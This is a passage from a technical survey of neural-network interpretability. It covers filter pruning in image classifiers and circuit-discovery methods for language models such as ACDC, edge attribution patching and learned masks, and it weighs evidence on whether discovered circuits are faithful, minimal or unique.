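3. Repeat with new orders and average the results for each filter.
4. Once a filter is clearly inside or outside the top 100, stop sampling it and concentrate on the uncertain ones.

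The early stop and the selective sampling each made the calculation about ten times faster. On a smaller network, the estimates correlated closely with those from ordinary sampling.

Removing the ten highest-ranked filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 30, or 0.17% of the total, reduced it to the level of guessing. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The most important filters were more common in the early layers, where they respond to simple properties such as vertical stripes or the contrast between black and white.

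This shows that the 30 filters are necessary, but they are not a small network that can recognise objects by itself. Later layers all depend on the early ones, so removing a few basic filters can ruin the input to the rest of the network. Removal therefore can't distinguish a filter that helps to identify zebras from one whose loss disrupts every later layer.

The category-specific version partly solves this problem. Ghorbani and Zou set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their value for one category. Removing the top 40 filters for zebras made the network fail on zebras but largely preserved its overall accuracy. One of these filters responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one important filter responded to people with bare arms, which suggests that the network partly relies on the people who usually appear with dumbbells.

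They also used the ranking to repair a network that identified gender from photos of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised its accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original test. In Inception-v3, removing 16 filters cut the success rate of an adversarial attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. The repaired network was still vulnerable to a new attack designed for it, so the removed filters were the ones the first attack had used rather than the source of the weakness.

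In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) looked for filters a network can lose by repeatedly deleting the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. They removed 102 of the 256 filters in the second layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and kept accuracy at 54% or more, compared with 57% for the full network. They also sorted the filters by eye into 30 groups that responded to similar patterns, and found that the procedure tended to leave at least one filter in each group.

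Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 17 in the first layer and 14 in the second responded to colour. Abbasi-Asl and Yu take this as a sign that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects. Their finding about groups suggests another explanation, that AlexNet has many similar colour filters and does not need them all. The share of colour filters among those that survived would help decide between the two. Averages may also obscure categories for which colour is essential. After compression of the second layer, 49% of the categories had lost no more than 3% in accuracy, and the rest had lost more.

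They also removed single filters, measured how much accuracy each category lost, and described each filter by the categories that lost the most. One filter in the fifth layer mattered most for categories such as arch bridges and soup bowls, which share a smooth curve. Another mattered for long objects such as oboes and banjos. These descriptions matched the image patches that activated the filters most strongly. The match makes the descriptions more convincing because the two methods are largely independent.

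### What has been retested on newer models

Most of these results come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2017. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces influential neurons from layer to layer in these models and finds that the resulting paths strongly affect predictions. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) finds and ablates sub-networks for visual concepts in three transformers and in convolutional networks. It takes the resulting loss of accuracy as evidence that its method works on both types of model.

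*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) also studies paths for single images, which it calls circuits. It uses transcoders, which are trained to replace a model's MLP parts and have features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Across 3,000 images, the circuits averaged 162 features but ranged from 16 to 643. An average path size, such as the 13.5% in VGG-16, may therefore be a poor estimate for any one image.

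*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) comes closest to a new test of the ideas behind contribution scores. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, it found an active neuron that contributed almost nothing overall because its effects along different routes to the output cancelled out. A single score per neuron would not show those opposing effects. In a vision transformer, it also found pairs of attention heads whose interaction changed sign from one image to another, which supports studying predictions one at a time.

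None of these papers appears to repeat the older measurements. Measuring the share of dead neurons in pruned paths would require a new definition of "dead", because vision transformers typically use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero. Nobody seems to have shown a current vision model collapsing as Inception-v3 did after losing 30 filters. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) reuses the estimation method, but to help a network learn several tasks in succession. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025) uses filter pruning to interpret models of brain responses, but those models are still built on convolutional networks. It is still an open question whether the category masks of Hu and colleagues or the colour result of Abbasi-Asl and Yu would hold in a vision transformer.

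## How is the part of a language model behind one behaviour found?

Most of the pruning methods for image classifiers remove filters or neurons and explain one photograph at a time. Researchers who study language models usually take many prompts that call for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence, and look for the circuit behind it. Most of these researchers remove connections instead of whole parts, because a part can matter to one later part and not to another.

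### The model as a graph

The residual stream makes it possible to cut a single connection, because each part's input is a sum of earlier outputs:

input to v = token embeddings + output of u₁ + output of u₂ + …

To cut the connection from u₁ to v, researchers change u₁'s term in the sum that forms v's input, usually to the value it takes on a different prompt. Every other part still receives u₁'s real output. We can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the token embeddings, the attention heads, the MLPs and the final output, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds a later node's input.

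GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which make 158 nodes with the input and output. Each head has three separate inputs. Its query and key determine which tokens it attends to, and its value determines what it copies from them. If we count the edges into each of these inputs separately, 31,320 edges lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. Conmy and colleagues give 32,923. The difference is 432, or three for each head, so they probably also count the links between a head and its own inputs.

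Researchers can choose how detailed the graph is. It could have a node for every neuron, or a separate node for each head at each token position. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, one head does two jobs at two different positions. Conmy and colleagues left out positions to save time, so their graph has a single node for that head and doesn't distinguish the two jobs.

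### A circuit found by hand

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit behind a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. The replacement values came from versions of the sentence with three unrelated names, which have no right answer. They first looked for heads that change the lead through their direct contribution to the output, and found only a few, all in the last layers. Three of these attend to a name and copy it. They then looked for heads that change what those three attend to, and continued in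 this way towards the start of the model. The main steps in the circuit they found are:

1. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first one and record that the name is a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject"), active at the last word, use this record to steer the next group away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

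The record is mostly a position in the sentence. Changing the position signal from the heads that detect repeats reduced the lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including backup heads and negative name movers, which make the right name less likely. On its own, it reproduces 87% of the model's lead. A smaller version without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but random knockouts easily showed that it was missing parts. The full circuit also failed the hardest of these tests, in which a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09.

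The circuit suggested a weakness in the model. If GPT-2 finds the right name by avoiding the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while mentioning John a third time lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. They left every MLP running, so their account doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute, although the model could not do the task when all the MLPs except the first were switched off.

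### Removing one edge at a time

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many experiments, which the stepwise search of Conmy and colleagues automates. The algorithm is called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Working back from the output, it tests the incoming edges of each node, by default starting with those from later layers. To test an edge, it gives that edge its value on an altered prompt and measures how far the predictions move from the full model's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

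D = Σ p · log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the full model and the pruned model give to each possible next token. D is 0 when p and q are identical. If the full model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the pruned model gives each 0.5, D is about 0.37. ACDC removes an edge permanently if doing so raises the average D by less than a threshold τ.

Suppose that four edges raise the divergence by 0.01, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.05, that their effects simply add up, and that τ is 0.04.

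| Edge | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | remove |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.30 | keep |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | remove |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | keep |

The circuit consists of edges 2 and 4 and has a divergence of 0.03. The threshold applies to each removal, not to the total, so small increases in divergence can add up. Removing 100 edges that each add 0.03 would produce a divergence of 3, even though every removal would pass the test.

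The order of testing doesn't matter when the edges' effects add up, but it can when edges interact. Suppose edge 4 corrects what edge 3 carries, so that removing both raises the divergence by only 0.04 instead of 0.07. In the order above, removing edge 4 then raises it by only 0.02, from 0.03 to 0.05, so ACDC removes edge 4 and the circuit is edge 2 alone. If ACDC tests edge 4 before edge 3, the increase is still 0.05 and edge 4 stays. If two edges back each other up, as A and B did in the earlier example, ACDC keeps whichever it tests last.

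On the name task, a threshold of 0.0575 left nine heads, all of which were in the circuit found by hand. This run took eight minutes on one high-end processor and used a simpler graph that didn't separate each head's three inputs. A lower threshold of 0.00398 left 443 edges. The resulting circuit included the negative name movers, which the first run had missed, but also heads that weren't in the circuit found by hand.

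The choice of measure affects what a search finds. If ACDC maximises the lead of the right name, removing a negative name mover looks like an improvement, so the search removes it. Circuits found this way can also favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. In some experiments their lead exceeded 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same kind of prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer divergence mainly because it penalises a change in either direction.

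### Estimating every edge from a gradient

ACDC runs the model again for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of every edge from one gradient calculation:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂zᵥ

The first factor is the difference between u's outputs on the altered and original prompts. The second is the gradient of the chosen measure L with respect to v's input, which measures how sensitive L is to small changes in that input. Their product estimates how much L would change if a researcher replaced u's contribution to v. The researcher can then keep the edges whose scores are largest in absolute value.

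The prediction assumes that L changes linearly, and it can be badly wrong when L does not. For example, let L = max(0, 1 − x), where x is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Replacing x raises L from 0 to 1, but L is flat around x = 2, so the gradient and the edge's score are both 0. If L is the divergence from the full model, every edge gets a score of 0, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been removed and its gradient there is zero.

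The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points on the path from the altered prompt's embeddings to the original's. If x changes linearly along this path and m is 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying by the change in x, which is −2, gives a score of 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. With more points, the estimate approaches 1.

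EAP-IG needs little enough compute to run on much larger models. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B to compare how the models handle factual gender ("the sister" and "she") and stereotypes ("the nurse" and "she"). They looked for the smallest circuits that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes fully recovered the model's performance on a factual task, predicting gender from pronouns. Removing the neurons most responsible for stereotypes also damaged factual predictions, as one would expect if the two share many parts.

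### Learning all the switches together

The methods above judge edges separately. A third family of methods gives every edge or node a switch m between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the switches at once. The next part of the model receives a blend of the two values, m × original + (1 − m) × replacement, and training minimises

loss = divergence from the full model + λ × number of switches on

A larger λ produces a smaller circuit.

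Training adjusts numbers by small amounts, and a plain on/off switch can't move by a small amount. Allowing any value between 0 and 1 avoids that problem, but the result may be a mass of half-open switches instead of a circuit. A common solution is to train a number a that controls how likely the switch is to be open:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + a)/0.66), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
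2. Stretch the result to 1.2s − 0.1, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
3. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

When a is 0, the switch is fully closed in 17% of draws, fully open in 17% and partly open in the rest. When a is −4, it is fully closed in 92% of draws. The chance that it is at least partly open is σ(a + 1.58), which changes smoothly with a, so training can penalise the sum of these chances over all switches instead of the number of open switches. After training, a switch counts as open if this chance is above one half.

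Cao, Sanh and Rush proposed subnetwork probing in 2021. They masked a model's weights to see whether a linear probe could still extract linguistic information from what remained. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to find circuits. They dropped the probe, masked attention heads and MLPs instead of weights, and trained the mask so that the masked model's predictions matched the full model's.

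Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) puts the switches on edges. When a switch is off, the method replaces the edge's value with one from an altered prompt or with an average. DiscoGP (Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses zero instead. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that it does this because the other replacement values still carry a lot of information, so a circuit that works with them may fail when it runs alone. DiscoGP also rounds every switch to 0 or 1 when it runs the model, but calculates gradients as though it hadn't rounded. Its loss rewards the right answer, a small circuit and completeness. Researchers can check completeness by running only the edges left out of the circuit. In one example from Chen, Jin and colleagues, those edges chose the right name 46% of the time, about as often as guessing between two names would.

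### Masks on blocks, heads and neurons

The number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so a graph of individual neurons is too large to search edge by edge. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts switches on the nodes instead. Each attention block, MLP block, attention head and neuron has its own switch, and one training run sets them all. Switching off a block also switches off everything inside it. GPT-2 small needs only 55,465 switches.

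On the name task, the method kept 34 of the 144 heads and half of the 12 MLPs. It removed 74% of the neurons in the first layer of the MLPs and 60% of those in the second. On a task that asks for a year later than the one in the prompt, it kept only nine heads, and layers 2 to 5 were completely inactive. Searches over edges had kept almost every MLP whole. Part of this contrast arises because Haider and colleagues counted a node in an edge-based circuit as removed only if it had lost all its connections.

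The circuit for the name task also differs from the hand-found one. It contains no attention heads from layer 8, where two of the four S-inhibition heads are. The two in layer 7 may be enough, or other parts may do the same work. The two circuits don't directly contradict each other, because the prompts and replacement values were different. Still, a circuit can match the model's answers without containing every head that a careful manual study identified. Another limitation is that a list of nodes doesn't show which of them exchange information. Haider and colleagues could recover part of this by pruning edges afterwards, which raised the share of edges removed on the name task from 93.4% to 97.1%.

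### A search that carries over to new behaviours

Every method so far starts again for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train one program, called a policy, to prune GPT-2 small for many behaviours. EAP-IG first ranks the edges, and the policy works on the top 3,000. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut everything leaving one node, or stop. It measures faithfulness as

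f = 1 − D/D₀

where D is the circuit's divergence from the full model and D₀ is the divergence when every edge is cut. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The policy earns reward for removing edges and a heavy penalty if f falls below a target.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of three tasks, then froze it and tested it on seven new behaviours, such as completing acronyms and naming capital cities. It found circuits with f between 0.83 and 1.00, containing 480 to 1,175 edges. Training it briefly on each behaviour produced smaller circuits that were at least as faithful. Policies trained from scratch for more than twice as long found circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger, so the original policy had evidently learned something about pruning in general.

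However, EAP-IG removes about 91% of the edges before the policy starts, so a fair test compares the policy's circuits with the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges. The policy's circuits were at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours, so it adds something to the ranking. The ranking also limits the policy. Khadka had to leave out induction, a well-known and heavily studied behaviour in which a model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit required keeping about 16,000 edges, half the graph. Difficulties like this are one reason that some researchers train models to be sparse from the start.

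### Which search works best?

Conmy and colleagues compared how well three methods recovered circuits that people had found by hand. The table gives the AUC, roughly the chance that a method ranks an edge in the hand-found circuit above one outside it. The gradient method is their adaptation of an older method for ranking heads, and is almost the same as attribution patching.

| Task and measure | ACDC | Gradient | Subnetwork probing |
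|---|---|---|---|
| Right name, divergence | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Later year, divergence | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Right name, task score | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Later year, task score | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

ACDC did best on average when it used divergence and worst when it used the task's own score. But its most impressive single result came from a run that used the task score, which kept 68 edges for the later-year task, all of them in the hand-found circuit. The task score can evidently work well with the right setting, but a researcher studying a new behaviour has no hand-found circuit to help choose that setting. The hand-found circuits are also imperfect targets. For the name task, the researchers had to fill in many edges by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 edges.

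Haider and colleagues compared newer methods by cost and by how well the circuits performed. These are their results for the name task on GPT-2:

| Method | Time | Memory | Edges removed | Divergence | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 21 seconds | 73 GB | 96.7% | 2.45 | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 33 GB | 94.8% | 0.17 | 95% |
| DiscoGP | 49 minutes | 18 GB | 98.5% | 6.69 | 93% |
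| Node pruning | 6 minutes | 6 GB | 93.7% | 0.47 | 96% |

Edge Pruning matched the full model most closely, and node pruning used the fewest computing resources of the learned masks. EAP's memory use was high because this version loaded all the data at once, so it is weak evidence about the method itself. DiscoGP usually chose the right name, but its predictions were otherwise far from the model's. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit, because a circuit can choose the right name while giving every other word a very different probability than the model does. DiscoGP also sets removed edges to zero, and Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the comparison.

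EAP's score of 0% means its circuit preferred the wrong name in every test sentence. Khadka found that EAP-IG needed about the same number of edges, 1,000, to reach a faithfulness of 0.91 on the same task. The averaged gradient may explain much of the improvement, although the two studies used different prompts and ways of selecting edges.

Khadka also measured how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, and how many times it had to run the model. Khadka scored the edges for EAP-IG with two different measures, and the table gives the better result:

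| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 211 edges, 11,918 runs | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 runs |
| Later year | 84 edges, 4,383 runs | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 runs |
| Simple syllogism | 108 edges, 7,682 runs | missed at 3,000 | 290 edges, 2,446 runs |
| Capital cities | missed (best 0.72) | 3,000 edges | 650 edges (0.89), 2,364 runs |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours tested, as expected from a method that tests edges directly. EAP-IG needs almost no computation after the scoring and does nearly as well when the behaviour depends on a few edges. When the behaviour is spread over more edges, EAP-IG can need all 3,000 it is allowed, or fail to find a faithful circuit even with those. MechRL's circuits are larger than ACDC's, and its run counts leave out about 600,000 runs of initial training and roughly 40,000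 more for each new behaviour, so Khadka claims no saving in total computation. At present, MechRL is more useful as evidence that pruning skill can transfer than as a practical replacement for the other methods.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, was meant to give such comparisons a common standard. According to Chen, Jin and colleagues, it gives higher scores to circuits that perform the task well with as few components as possible. Veloso and Schütze chose EAP-IG because it had the best results on the benchmark's circuit track. Chen, Jin and colleagues write that learned masks tend to do better than step-by-step searches, and that DiscoGP has the strongest reported results. Both claims may be right, because they rest on different tests. Khadka's results differ widely between behaviours, which suggests that an overall ranking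 is a weak guide to any particular task. A model can also contain several good circuits for one task that share few edges, so a higher score doesn't show that a method has found the only one.

### How large a model can they handle?

Most of these comparisons use GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Chen, Jin and colleagues report their main results on GPT-2 because it is the only model that all the earlier methods support. The published tests of ACDC and MechRL described above use no model larger than GPT-2 small.

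Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the graph. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives about 1.6 million edges if every head has its own three inputs. That is 49 times as many as in GPT-2 small, and each run of the model uses about 65 times as many weights. Testing every edge separately would therefore take roughly 3,000 times as much computation as in GPT-2 small.

Gradient estimates avoid most of this computation, as Veloso and Schütze showed on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion weights. Haider and colleagues applied node pruning to Llama-3.1-8B on a single processor with 40 GB of memory, and removed 91% of the heads for the name task. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the method kept 58 of 512 heads, and runs with different random starts kept mostly the same ones. Some heads in the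 last two layers attended to the right name and raised its score, while others lowered the score of the repeated name, much as in the circuit Wang and colleagues traced by hand in GPT-2.

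## Is the sub-network that is found the one the full model uses?

A typical search might find a set of edges that choose the right name 95% of the time when everything else is off. Concluding that the full model uses these edges to choose the name assumes that a small part of the model could hardly reproduce the behaviour unless it was also responsible for it in the full model. This assumption can fail if the search assembled the behaviour itself, if the test was easy to pass, if the match holds only for the prompts tested, or if quite different sub-networks would have done as well.

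### What a search can find in random weights

A mask leaves the remaining weights as they were, so it may seem unable to create an ability. But selection can do a lot when there is enough to select from. Suppose eight connections carry the same input x to an output that adds them up, and their weights are random:

0.62, −0.35, 0.91, −0.78, 0.27, −0.54, 0.73, 0.48

The full network outputs 1.34x for an input x. A researcher looking for a part that copies its input can keep only the weights 0.73 and 0.27, which together output exactly x. The researcher has then found a "copying circuit" in a network that nobody trained to copy and that doesn't copy as a whole.

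Chang and Bergen's large-scale search for word-pair sub-networks also did well on a model with random weights, which makes the trained model's score much less impressive than it would look alone. A good control is to run the same search, with the same limit on size, on a randomly weighted copy of the model. If the copy does nearly as well, the full model may still use the sub-network found in the trained weights, but the sub-network's score is no longer good evidence that it does. Other evidence is then needed, such as how much the full model's performance drops when the sub-network is removed.

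The control matters most for large sub-networks. There are about 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so the choice can encode about 6,400 yes/no answers, enough in principle to fit the answers to a few thousand prompts. A choice of three edges can encode only about 42, so if three edges perform a task on many prompts, most of the ability must come from the weights. This doesn't show whether the full model uses the weights in that way.

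### The test helps to determine the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they measure a circuit's faithfulness:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what replacement value to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a run on the original prompt or repair a run on an altered one
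- whether to change the parts inside the circuit or those outside it

In a comparison of seven published studies, no two made all six choices the same way, so their scores are not on a common scale.

A circuit's score can depend on whether researchers ablate nodes or edges. Suppose a head u adds 2 points to the right answer through a later head v and 1 point directly, and the proposed circuit includes only the route through v. If researchers ablate every node outside the circuit, both of u's routes remain and the circuit scores all 3 points. If they ablate every edge outside the circuit, it scores 2 of the 3 points, or 67%. Wang and colleagues described their name circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so the heads they kept could still pass information along routes outside the circuit.

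Restoring the circuit's parts to their original values in an altered run has a similar weakness, because information about the original prompt can leave the circuit through edges that aren't part of it. Running the original prompt and altering every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

The replacement value can also change which circuit a search finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC on the name task with both kinds of replacement value, using the same threshold. ACDC kept an average of 353 edges when it replaced activations with values from an altered prompt, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros.

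Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation. For example, if activations outside the circuit are replaced with values from similar sentences about other people, those values already indicate that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to decide which name. If they are replaced with zeros, the circuit also has to supply everything else it needs. Neither test is wrong, but a circuit that passes the first one explains how the model tells "Mary" from "John" rather than how it completes the sentence.

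### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three statistical tests:

1. Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the examples.
2. Independence: after the circuit is knocked out, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
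3. Minimality: removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to two circuits that people had built into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | pass | pass | pass |
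| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Right name | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

All four discovered circuits failed the equivalence test, but that test counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, not by how much. It would fail a circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every example, and pass one that scored far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest. The independence test is also strict, because an unusual name could make both the full model and the model left after removing the circuit slightly less certain. Their scores would then be related even if the remaining model could not do the task.

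The name circuit fails on minimality, perhaps partly because researchers filled in edges by connecting whole classes of heads, and the model probably doesn't need some of those edges.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues also compared the published circuits with random circuits from the same models, and concluded that the published ones were far from random. The published circuits therefore seem to contain something real, although removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well those two approximated the model. This comparison does not replace the control on random weights, because the random circuits came from trained models and no search had optimised them.

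### Agreement on familiar inputs

One reason to explain a model is to predict how it will behave on untested inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They simplified the information that attention heads use rather than removing parts of the model, but the same question applies to pruned models.

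The models were small two-layer transformers trained on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket that matched an opening one at least ten positions earlier. The first layer seems to calculate how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second seems to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth.

The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention. One method reduced the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, to the few directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd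 or even, but lost the finer distinctions needed for new patterns.

Another method put all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading it over several. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns, but on brackets nested deeper than any in training it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave too much to others, and the simplification removed this flaw. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would therefore expect the original to succeed on sequences where it fails.

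The effect was less uniform in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, but its effect on Java functions with deeper nesting was not noticeably different from its effect on those with familiar nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest this is because code offers other clues to the right bracket. The largest differences came when the models had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. When the simplified head was one that appeared to copy earlier text, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of these predictions in Java and as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

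Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might reduce the problem, but a model can also represent important information weakly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to output two unrelated facts about a list of 32 on/off inputs. The easy fact was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer, and a plot of the two main directions of variation showed only the easy fact. A simplification that kept just those two directions would lose the hard fact, even though the network's outputs depend on both facts.

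The circuit that a search finds also depends on the prompts used. When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts and reran edge attribution patching, the gradient method, it selected different edges. A useful check is therefore to find the circuit on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on others that differ in wording, length or difficulty.

### Matching the model without matching what makes it accurate

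A close match can leave out the part of the network's behaviour that makes it accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The table gives R², the share of variation that a model explains:

| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
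| Linear model trained to copy the network | 0.67 |

The copy explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, yet it predicted actual costs worse than an ordinary linear model. This gap is suspiciously large, because if all the models were fitted and scored on the same data, a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Differences between the training and test data probably explain part of the result.

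In a second experiment, on house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range. The linear copy matched the network about equally well in that range and in the top 10%, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. Its typical error was 0.20 larger than the network's in the middle range but 0.09 smaller at the top. How well the copy matched the network therefore did not indicate which model would be more accurate.

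These linear models have their own weights, so the experiments are not evidence about the network's mechanism. They do suggest reporting both a sub-network's accuracy on the task and its agreement with the full model, especially on examples that a simpler model gets wrong.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Even a sub-network that passes all these tests may have rivals. A toy example in Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how this can happen. The network has two on/off inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

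| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ each |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is on", and the network combines all six outputs with this operation. Two equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, which leaves x₂. The part v₁ alone gives this answer. So do v₂ and v₄ together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no parts and work differently, since one copies an input and the other combines two signals. Both match the full network on every possible input, so we could not choose between them by testing more inputs.

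*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in networks that had learned simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation, which ruled out an imperfect search as the cause. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour of the same network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network also gave no single answer, because several algorithms fitted the same network and one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

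Tiny networks might be unusual in this respect, so Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP to find a sub-network for the name task, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Sub-network | Edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the remaining model |
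|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two sub-networks share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random selections of the same sizes from about 32,500 edges would share about 46 (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500), and rarely more than about 65. The overlap is therefore about twice what chance would give, though Chen, Jin and colleagues call it close to chance, and this was with a penalty that discouraged shared edges. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starts found sub-networks of 897 and 971 edges that shared 292, about 11 times as many as chance would give. The search clearly selects some edges more often than others, even though it can find a sub-network without most of them.

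Eight other tasks gave similar results, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%. The pattern also appeared in Pythia-160M, another small model, although its sub-networks averaged only about 80% on the name task. The two sub-networks for the name task in GPT-2 differed more in their connections than in their components. They shared 64% of the heads and MLPs that either one used, compared with about 54% for random selections of the same sizes.

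### Are the rivals really separate?

The accuracy of the model without A suggests that A and B are less independent than they look. B gets every answer right when it runs alone, but the model without A does no better than guessing, even though it keeps 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or other edges that remain interfere with B. The search also rewards sub-networks whose removal makes the task fail, which favors edges that are hard to do without.

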